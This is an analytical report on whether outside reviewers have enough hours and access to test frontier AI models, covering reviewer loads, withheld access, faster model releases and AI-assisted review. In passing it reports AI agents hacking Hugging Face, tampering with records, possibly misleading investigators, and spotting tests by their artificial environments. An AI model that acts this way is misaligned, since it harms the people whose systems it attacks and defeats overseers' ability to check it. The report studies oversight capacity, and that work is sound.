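|---|---|---|---|
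| Autonomy, AI research and misaligned behaviour | 15,900 | 25,900 | 0.61 |
| Attacks on safeguards | 8,500 | 10,300 | 0.82 |
| Cyberattacks | 15,900 | 17,500 | 0.91 |
| Biology and chemistry | 15,900 | 17,500 | 0.91 |
| Manipulation of people | 15,900 | 7,900 | 2.0 |

Manipulation specialists could cover about 20 full reviews a year. Of the two combinations that fit, only the one with the narrow rule is feasible for them, at a load of 0.98. Under the wide rule, their load is 3.5, far more than they could handle. The hours needed may be somewhat overestimated, because the estimate for moderate reviews gives manipulation tests only about half as much time as the others, but a small reduction wouldn't close this gap.

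The 10,000 spare hours in autonomy exceed the shortfall of 8,000, but most of the people with those hours work at METR and Apollo, where they test whether models can do research or deceive their overseers. Measuring whether a model can change people's minds usually requires experiments with human participants, which take different skills and, if they are large, more than 20 days.

Biology reviewers have the same load as reviewers overall, but less room for a surge. They supply the equivalent of about ten full-time people. With ten-day windows, the limited biology reviews of Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol would have needed 11 people at once in the first week of November. With the 15 days that SecureBio actually had, eight would have been enough. The wide rule would also have added OpenAI's model specialised in the life sciences, whose *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is dated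 30 October.

### When several reviewers test one model

The count assumes one review per model, but several bodies usually review the same model. If a second team repeated every limited review, the loads would double, to 0.89 under the narrow rule and 1.82 under the middle one. Critics of the present arrangement could therefore fairly say that reviewers are short of time partly because they waste hours on duplicate reviews.

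Much of the testing that looks repeated is different organisations covering different parts of one large review. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra on virology questions, on rebuilding published biological software and on evading DNA screening. Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). UK AISI examined the model's alignment, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports how the model and two earlier ones attacked a simulated company network. The loads already include the hours for all of these tests.

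Having a second team repeat a search is sometimes worthwhile. Under the formula for the chance of missing a weakness, two teams that each search for 100 hours do exactly as well as one team that searches for 200. A second team is more useful than extra hours from the first only if the first has blind spots. The table compares doubling one team's hours with splitting the same total between two teams, assuming that each team would never think of one in five weaknesses, however long it searched, and that the two teams' blind spots are unrelated.

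| Total search, as a multiple of the average time to find the weakness | Chance that one team misses it | Chance that two teams both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 24% |
| 6 | 20% | 6% |

Splitting a short review between two teams gains little, and because teams are scarce, the second would do more good on a model nobody has examined. For a long review of a dangerous model, adding a second team helps far more than giving the first team extra weeks.

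The least useful repeated reviews are those caused by secrecy. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors. Another reviewer who wanted to check the conclusions would have to negotiate the same access and repeat much of the work.

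The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, funded by voluntary company fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, mainly to stop developers from choosing their own examiners. The paper goes too far in claiming that safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies and the vendors they select, since government institutes also test models. But the proposed body could also decide when to pay for a second team of auditors, which now happens more or less by chance.

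### When reviewers have no model to test

Reviewers can't use their hours without access to the models, and UK AISI, which has the most reviewer-hours, went without access twice in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, as Ruberry (2026) also reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. METR did test the new model, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings agreed with its own assessment of AI research risk.

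Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House's request to withhold new models from the institute applied to all three. An American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The Straits Times reported the reversal in October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

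Fifty more British testers would have produced no extra pre-release reviews of the models withheld in September. Calculating load from headcount therefore overstates what reviewers can do, so supply should include only the hours of people who have access to the model. Without UK AISI, the middle supply estimate falls from 79,200 to 46,800 hours, and the load for limited reviews rises from 0.44 to 0.75 under the narrow rule and from 0.91 to 1.54 under the middle rule. Losing access at one institute can thus leave the others short of hours.

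Testing in sequence makes this worse, because the smallest government tester goes first. The American centre's 20 or so people would take 55 working days to finish one limited review of four risks if they spent a fifth of their time on it. Working on it full-time, they would take 11. Other American agencies also test models, so the real delay should be shorter, but Britain's 100 technical staff could still have to wait for the American tests to finish.

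Whether access or reviewer-hours is the tighter limit also depends on the depth of review. Limited reviews need only black-box access, which developers grant fairly often, so hours soon become the constraint. Deep reviews need white-box access to all of a company's models, and no outside reviewer yet has that for a full year. The shortage of hours implied by the loads of 1.25 to 3.75 for deep reviews would therefore appear only once developers had granted that access.

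## Repeating the comparison for a faster succession of models

The loads estimated so far are for 2026, but a regulator who writes a review rule now will mostly apply it to later models, which may arrive faster. The three scenarios below start from the narrow rule, which covers five American companies. On average, each company released four models in 2026 that advanced its own frontier, or one every 91 days.

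In the steady scenario, that interval stays the same. In the halving scenario, it halves every year, so the number of reviews due doubles each year. In the AI-run scenario, AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, and by 2027 each company has a new internal generation about every three weeks. The number of reviews due then quadruples in one year.

| Scenario | Full reviews due in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 | Days between generations at one company in 2027 |
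|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 20 | 20 | 91 |
| Halving | 20 | 40 | 80 | 46 |
| AI-run | 20 | 80 | 80 or more | 23 |

The AI-run row includes generations that a company uses only internally. A rule tied to public release would not cover most of them, so reviewers' workload under that rule could stay at the 2026 level while the newest models went unreviewed.

### Faster gains and more frequent models

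Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task a model can handle, are doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

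It doesn't follow that models now arrive twice as often, because:

New frontier models per year = capability gained per year ÷ capability gained per model

If a company releases a model whenever it is a fixed amount better than the last, doubling the pace of progress doubles the number of reviews. The number of reviews stays the same if the company instead releases models on a fixed schedule, but each model then improves more on the last.

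Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists the models that set a new record on its capabilities index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Four new records between 31 March and 7 October 2025 raised the top score from 144.6 to 150.3. The next four, up to 5 March 2026, raised it to 158.6. Records came about 28 per cent more often in the later period, but the top score rose about 86 per cent faster, so each record raised the score by more on average. Four of the eight record-setting models were "pro" versions of OpenAI models, which the count of reviews treats as settings rather than new models.

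The release dates for 2026 mostly support the steady scenario. The gaps between the OpenAI models that advanced the company's frontier were 28, 49, 64, 69 and 75 days, so they lengthened all year. Anthropic's ranged from about 60 to 84 days with no clear trend. Counting all its new models, Anthropic launched one every 24 days on average from 5 February to the end of June, and one every 22 days from then until 9 November. Google released Gemini 4 Argon more than seven months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, following "months of delays", according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

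One year of release dates can't rule out the halving scenario. Companies may start to release smaller improvements more often, especially if they are racing each other. But so far, faster progress has mainly led to larger improvements in each release.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The METR assessment behind that report measured how fast benchmark scores rose, not how often Anthropic finished a model.

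### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record and proposed perplexity as a measure that companies could share.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's 13 models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

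The steep line may be a one-off, which would make it weaker evidence for the faster scenarios than it looks. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so the base model of early 2026 released two years of research at once. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten again. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

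Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure equivalent to perplexity, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

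Growth in general capability scores hasn't sped up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation that METR offered on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so a better base model may not yet score much higher.

The length of a training run may be the most useful number here for counting reviews. Outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months, and gw infers a gap of five to six months between OpenAI's last two base models. A company could therefore have a new generation every three weeks only if most generations shared a base model and differed in their later training. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows that such a generation can still be a large advance.

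### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The strongest public evidence for the AI-run scenario is METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called that guess substantially uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one.

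Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two for overall progress to double. More computing power also drives progress, so algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

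The square depends on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The argument also gives some reason for less alarm, because if researchers who work ten times as fast only double the rate of progress, a company would need much more than a tenfold speed-up to go from a new frontier model every two months to one every three weeks.

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, infers that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done, though others at METR disagree. More code isn't necessarily more research, because a team that tests more ideas may not find good ones any more often.

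Google has given two accounts of how much AI speeds up its AI research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration and finds that humans remain involved as AI automates some components. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be true if AI speeds up some steps a lot and the whole process only a little. The report and the interview also have different audiences, and neither gives outsiders enough data to choose between the accounts.

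Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizons that Naam derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

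METR's tests suggest a similar gap. In November it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check the choice of a research direction.

Computing power may be the harder limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a lack of computing power stops faster labour from helping at all. The doubling doesn't rule out a shortage that limits progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more worried, because METR saw no bottleneck and a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

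There is therefore good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and AI is probably causing much of the speedup. A new internal model generation every three weeks is still a projection, but it is plausible enough to plan for, since Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence and outsiders might not learn of the change until months later.

### When the load reaches 1

Suppose that demand and supply each grow by a constant factor every year:

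Load after t years = load now × (demand growth ÷ supply growth)^t

Setting the load after t years to 1 and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

Years until load reaches 1 = ln(1 ÷ load now) ÷ (ln demand growth − ln supply growth)

With a load of 0.25, demand that quadruples each year and supply that grows by half, the reviewers run out of spare hours after ln 4 ÷ (ln 4 − ln 1.5) = 1.39 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.4 years (17 months). Doubling the number of reviewers at the start would add only about eight months, because growing demand would soon absorb the extra hours.

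The 50 per cent annual growth in supply is an assumption. UK AISI's technical staff roughly tripled in two years, or about 73 per cent growth a year, while the American centre's funding stayed flat for three years. The table uses the two limited-review loads for 2026 that were below 1 and keeps the hours per review constant.

| Load in 2026 | Halving, supply flat | Halving, supply up by half a year | AI-run, supply flat | AI-run, supply up by half a year |
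|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (narrow rule) | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7 months | 10 months |
| 0.91 (middle rule) | 7 weeks | 4 months | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |

How long reviewer-hours last depends heavily on the starting load. Under the middle rule, reviewers would run out of hours within months in either scenario, too soon for hiring to help much. Under the narrow rule, they would have almost three years in the halving scenario if supply kept growing, and nearly six if it grew by 73 per cent a year, as UK AISI's staff did.

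In the steady scenario, growing supply reduces the load. Moderate reviews would become possible in about five months under the narrow rule, where the load was 1.19 in 2026, and in a little over two years under the middle rule. A regulator who expected this scenario could reasonably set a demanding standard now and phase it in.

The crossing time is also somewhat optimistic, because queues become long even before the load reaches 1. A limit of 0.8 shortens the 2.9 years in the table to 2.1. Demand can't quadruple for many years in a row, so the formula suits the AI-run scenario only for about the first year.

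### Whether each review takes longer

Demand is the number of reviews multiplied by the hours each one takes, so the two growth factors multiply. If the number of reviews doubles each year and the hours per review grow by 25 per cent each year, demand grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The narrow rule's crossing time then falls from 2.9 years to 1.6. In the steady scenario, hours per review would have to grow by more than half each year for the load to rise.

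Bigger steps between models probably raise the reviewer-hours each model needs, so faster progress adds work even if it doesn't increase the number of models. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and reviewers will need tasks of around 270 hours to find a model's limit.

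Suppose a test suite has 20 tasks of that kind, and three people attempt each one to establish how long it takes a human. At 27 hours per attempt, that is 1,620 hours of skilled work. At 270 hours, it is 16,200, more than the 10,000 assumed earlier for a whole suite. The loads leave out these hours because they count as test-building, but someone still has to find people to do the work.

METR has avoided much of this work by estimating human times instead of measuring them. When it updated its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Estimating the times makes the results less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the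 usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The analysis also gets harder because, according to METR (2026), the results depend more on statistical choices as models solve more of the suite. METR's correction of one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal proportional increases in time horizon were not equally difficult. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Reviewers who rely on a steady doubling to judge how far a new model has advanced could therefore overestimate or underestimate its progress.

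Reviewers will also have to spend more time making tests realistic. METR's *Notes* describe a November study in which recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looked fake. An earlier note reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed a standard automated test, so people have to read the models' work, which is getting longer.

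UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The warning was about computing budgets. A model may succeed at a cyberattack only if it runs for a long time, so a test with a small computing budget can understate the danger. Extra computing mainly requires money rather than reviewer-hours, but long runs also produce more transcripts and take up more of the testing window.

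METR's assessment of Anthropic is one of the few reviews with a published staffing figure. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working there for 11 weeks, and that they held about 15 interviews. That is about 1,100 hours on a single question, whether AI is speeding up research. The estimate for a moderate review allows 600 hours for checking the developer's safety case on all four risks. METR also analysed internal data itself, which goes beyond checking a document, but the comparison suggests that the estimate is too low for the questions that matter most in the AI-run scenario.

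No one has timed the same kind of review on successive models, so the 25 per cent in the example above is only an illustration. Reusing tests and getting help from AI could reduce the hours instead.

### When models change faster than reviewers can report

Some of the time a review takes doesn't shrink when more people join. Reviewers wait for access, for long test runs to finish, for the developer's answers, and for its check of the facts. If that waiting takes w working days:

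Shortest review in working days = w + hours ÷ (8 × number of people)

During its review of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio reported early findings on 30 October and then waited five working days for new configurations. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report took 37 working days, though it may have needed only about 150 hours of work. The next table assumes ten working days of waiting and a limited 1,760-hour review of all four risks.

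| People on the review | Working days |
|---|---|
| 11 | 30 |
| 22 | 20 |
| 44 | 15 |
| 200 | 11 |

A 23-day interval between generations contains about 16 working days. Finishing the review in that time would take at least 37 people for one company's model, close to the full-time equivalent of every qualified outsider in 2026. If the waiting took 16 days or more, no number of people would be enough.

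Extra staff could still help cover every generation, because several teams can review different models at the same time. But each team would report on a model that the developer had already replaced. In the steady scenario, 91 days contain 65 working days, so reviewers can report in time if the developer gives them access early enough.

Some findings already arrive late. METR published its review of Anthropic's 11 February sabotage report on 12 March, 29 days later. When it published its review of the February research section on 8 May, Anthropic had already brought out both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Anthropic launched five new models in between, though it may already have been using the first of them internally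 in July.

METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it also thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Decision-makers should receive a finding like that before the next model is released. A delay of 113 days spans a little over one model generation at the average 2026 release pace, and would span about five in the AI-run scenario.

A finding that arrives after a model has been replaced is still useful if newer models have the same flaw. Generations that share a base model may share its hidden behaviours, and a weakness in how a company monitors its agents probably outlasts any one model. Measurements of capability become outdated fastest, since each new generation is built to be more capable.

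Developers could instead wait. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Pachocki that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. The time that checking takes would then set the pace of development. But Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could stay under a limit on loss and still produce a new generation every few weeks from the same base model, so companies would need other measures to slow the generations that reviewers would find hardest to keep up with.

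## Cutting the hours with company-wide reviews and AI assistance

Moderate reviews of every new model from eight developers would have taken 2.43 times the hours that outside reviewers had available in 2026. Company-wide reviews could reduce the number of full reviews, AI assistance could reduce the hours in each, and training could add reviewers. Developers could also release models less often.

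### Reviewing the company instead of each model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as it changes. Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so auditors can examine them in depth once or twice a year. A release, a training run or a serious incident triggers a shorter review. Automated monitoring covers things that can change any day, such as the settings of a public service, and alerts people when these differ from what the auditors approved.

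The main purpose is to avoid abstraction errors, but it also saves labour, because auditors don't have to examine the same security and decision-making again for every model:

Hours per year = D × (B + m × u + c)

D is the number of developers, and B is the hours for one company's annual review. Each developer releases m new frontier models a year, and each model needs an update of u hours. The time people spend following up monitoring alerts is c. Only the update hours grow with the number of models.

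Suppose the annual review takes 7,000 hours for each of the five American companies. That is 4,700 for a moderate review plus about 2,300 for the security and computing records that a moderate review leaves out. A thorough update could consist of limited reviews of all four risks, which take 1,760 hours in total. A light update could be a limited review of one risk, which takes 440. The table leaves out monitoring and compares the hours needed with the 79,200 available in 2026.

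| Approach, five developers | 4 models each a year (2026 pace) | 8 models each | 16 models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited review of every model | 35,200 hours, load 0.44 | 70,400 hours, load 0.89 | 140,800 hours, load 1.78 |
| Moderate review of every model | 94,000 hours, load 1.19 | 188,000 hours, load 2.37 | 376,000 hours, load 4.75 |
| Annual company review, thorough updates | 70,200 hours, load 0.89 | 105,400 hours, load 1.33 | 175,800 hours, load 2.22 |
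| Annual company review, light updates | 43,800 hours, load 0.55 | 52,600 hours, load 0.66 | 70,200 hours, load 0.89 |

Reviewers could keep up with light updates even if each company released 16 models a year, but thorough updates would overload them at eight. Monitoring adds little to the load, which would rise by 0.06 if one person per company spent half the year on alerts.

A full deep review of each company takes less labour than moderate reviews of its models only if the company releases more than 4.2 frontier models a year (19,800 ÷ 4,700).

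Some models need a more thorough update than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "relative" assessments, in which testers infer that a new model's biological risk is low because it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release. This inference isn't possible for a model that beats all its predecessors. The table counts only such models, so the row with thorough updates is more realistic.

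Someone also has to decide which changes trigger an update. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop a grade when they change. Information-security and aviation regulators already work in a similar way. But AI companies update their systems far more often, and experts have not agreed on how big a change must be to count. Counting small changes would bring back most of the work that the company review saved.

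### What a company review can miss about a new model

METR's first exercise with four companies, the Frontier Risk Report, ran from mid-February to mid-March 2026, and its second ran from August to October. Between the two, OpenAI advanced its own frontier twice, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and so did Anthropic, with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face in those months. Reviewers who relied on these exercises alone would have examined none of the four models before release.

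METR still thinks periodic company assessments look "much more promising" than assessing a single model when it goes public. It was writing about misalignment, where the danger can begin as soon as a company's staff use a model. The case for company assessments is weaker for biological misuse, which depends heavily on what one model knows and how well its safeguards work at public release. METR also still tests single models before release, as the list of its work in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows.

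Reviewers may also come to trust a process because it worked last time. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra directly and found in October that it had almost stopped refusing one kind of dangerous request. An auditor who had approved OpenAI's release process in the spring would have had no reason to expect that.

### How much time AI assistance can save

Suppose people must do a share p of a review themselves, and AI makes the rest a times faster. Then:

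Gain = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ a)

For a 100-hour review with p = 0.3 and a = 10, people spend 30 hours on their own share, and the other 70 hours shrink to seven. The review takes 37 hours, a reduction by a factor of about 2.7. Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs on more processors.

| Share people must do (p) | AI 3 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster |
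|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Once AI works about ten times faster than people, further speed saves little time unless people also hand over more of the work. At that speed, people could do at most about 35 per cent of a moderate review if the load is to fall from 2.43 to 1.

The task list for a moderate review gives a rough value for p, assuming that people do all the scoping and interviews, a quarter of the set-up, capability tests and transcript reading, and half of everything else, including the attacks on safeguards and the check of the safety case. People then keep about 2,050 of the 4,700 hours, so p is about 43 per cent. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the gain is 2.0 and the load falls to 1.2, which is still slightly too much work. The shares are guesses, but p is unlikely to be very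 small because scoping, interviews and judging a developer's argument are hard to hand over.

The formula also assumes that nobody needs to check what the AI produces. If every hour of work that AI takes over creates k hours of checking, then:

Gain = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 ÷ a + k))

With p = 0.3 and a = 10, the gain falls from 2.7 to 2.0 if k is 0.2, and to 1.4 if k is 0.5. A reviewer who needs half an hour to check work that would have taken an hour loses most of the benefit.

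### A test on the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

The best public test of AI-assisted review is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August 2026. The earlier estimate of 144 hours for its three investigators covers only their six days at OpenAI. According to METR's report, they also worked on it elsewhere on at least seven other days, which brings the total to about 310 hours. If all three had worked on it full-time from the first visit until publication on 26 August, they would have spent 480 hours.

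They had about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the text of the records alone to about 10,000 novels. If each novel takes eight hours to read, one person would need 80,000 hours to read the records, about as many hours as all outside reviewers combined had for reviews in 2026.

The investigators had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the records. In each of 12 sweeps, the model searched every record for one type of behaviour, and other agents then analysed and wrote up the results. The investigators concluded that AI had made the work "dramatically faster" and that a similar investigation would otherwise have been infeasible in the time. They didn't quantify the speedup. Dividing 80,000 hours by a few hundred would exaggerate it, because people wouldn't have read everything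 and the agents read less well than a careful person.

The bottleneck was checking the agents' analysis, which ran to well over 1,000 pages. Reading 1,000 pages at three minutes each takes 50 hours. Checking each page against the original records, at perhaps 15 minutes a page, takes 250 hours, more than the team spent on site. The investigators spot-checked what they could. They didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the 12 sweeps, and they read the analysis from a fourth quickly. They kept k in the formula low by leaving some of the checking undone.

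Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drew an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading, and so described those agents' conduct too charitably. METR thinks a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

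The investigators also could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the hack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using one of the models under investigation. An independent reviewer would prefer another company's model, but a developer may not let that model read its confidential records.

Delegating the reading to a model can also narrow an investigation. Sloan points out that a model asked to read documents answers the questions it is given, whereas a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. That happened here to some extent, when an early search for deception missed a type of record tampering that the investigators later treated as one of their main findings. They added a search for it only on their third visit, after follow-up work had turned up examples.

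Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the analysis of the records, thinks incidents are getting harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping people understand them. If so, the share of work that people must do will rise, or the quality of reviews will fall. But this case was extreme, with over a thousand agents working together for days. In an ordinary capability test, a computer can often check whether the model succeeded, so reviewers can trust the automated part more.

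The investigation used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. At $194 an hour, that sum would pay for about 2,060 reviewer-hours, at least four times the hours the three investigators worked. The sum is also within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit. OpenAI raised the agents' text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of a word). A developer that refused to raise such a limit could slow an AI-assisted review without formally denying access.

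AI did not shorten the wait for OpenAI. The investigators sent the company their second report on 7 August and received its comments and redactions on 12 August. The last round of redactions and edits took from 19 to 24 August.

Reviews like this one would add to the demand for reviewer-hours if they became routine. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least checking the work. Ten investigations a year at 480 hours each would take 4,800 hours, or 6 per cent of the hours available in 2026.

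### Measured gains from automated evaluation

The closest comparison of AI and human working times comes from accounting. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives AI agents financial auditing tasks and finds that they typically finish in seven to 12 minutes. Human auditors would take an estimated two to 12 hours, so the agents were roughly ten to 100 times faster. The human estimates exclude review by a senior auditor and the correction of mistakes, so the comparison provides a value for a but not for p or k.

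In another part of the benchmark, models had to correct completed audit documents, some of which contained errors. Claude Opus 5.5 improved them the most, raising the share that passed a strict check from 29 to 62 per cent. If a person had to redo the remaining 38 per cent from scratch, the work could go at most 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, times faster, however fast the model was. Most of the failed documents probably needed only small corrections, since the average partial score reached 95 per cent, but finding out which ones failed also takes time.

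Mathematicians who translate proofs into a form that computers can check divide the work in a similar way. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), auditor agents fix simple mistakes, such as a wrong convention, and write suggestions for the harder cases. The paper reports that this significantly reduces an expert's work, but it still requires human approval at each stage. Only a person can accept a theorem that has failed the automatic check, for instance because the source contains a misprint. AI safety reviewers can rely less on automated checks, because no proof checker can confirm that a model is harmless.

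Automated auditors can also catch things that people miss. In one case from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the reference solution to a test question dropped two samples that the question never mentioned. All five AI models caught this, but the human experts missed it. In another case, an expert added a formatting rule that the question didn't need, while the automated audit had correctly recommended less. Using both human experts and automated auditors improves a review but doesn't necessarily make it shorter.

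Automating the tests of a model's behaviour can make the results too reassuring. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes several tools in which one model, the auditor, plays a user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. One such system was used in testing Claude Opus 4 before its release. When the test calls for a user who wants to cause a catastrophe, existing auditors either refuse or fail to get harmful work out of the target, so the risk looks smaller than it is. *ANCHOR* proposes auditors that will play such a user. Until reviewers have them, people would need to do this work, which raises p for the attacks on safeguards.

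Automated auditors also have to invent the situations they test a model in, and a model can recognize a contrived situation as a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts the test from a real, public coding session. Anthropic did something similar for Mythos 5, using its own staff's sessions. Starting from real sessions could save reviewers some of the hours they spend making tests realistic. Outsiders can't easily copy Anthropic's version, because the sessions belong to the company.

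Most of this evidence fits a roughly twofold gain for a whole review, with a larger gain for routine testing and a smaller one for judging a developer's argument. A twofold gain would let reviewers do moderate reviews of all 20 models under the narrow rule, at a load of 0.6, but it would not be quite enough for the 41 full reviews under the middle rule.

### Training more reviewers

Closing the gap under the middle rule without these savings would take 63 more full-time reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose training programmes and an accreditation system, with a basic certificate and extra ones for fields such as biosecurity, but they don't estimate how long training takes. The estimate here assumes three months to recruit and vet each reviewer and six months to train them, during which an experienced reviewer spends a quarter of their time teaching.

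Teaching one recruit then takes 225 hours of an experienced reviewer's time, and teaching 63 takes about 14,200. If those hours came out of reviews, the supply in the training year would fall from 79,200 to 65,000 hours and the load would rise from 2.43 to about 3.0. The shortage would therefore get worse during training, though a full-time recruit makes up for the lost hours within about seven weeks of finishing.

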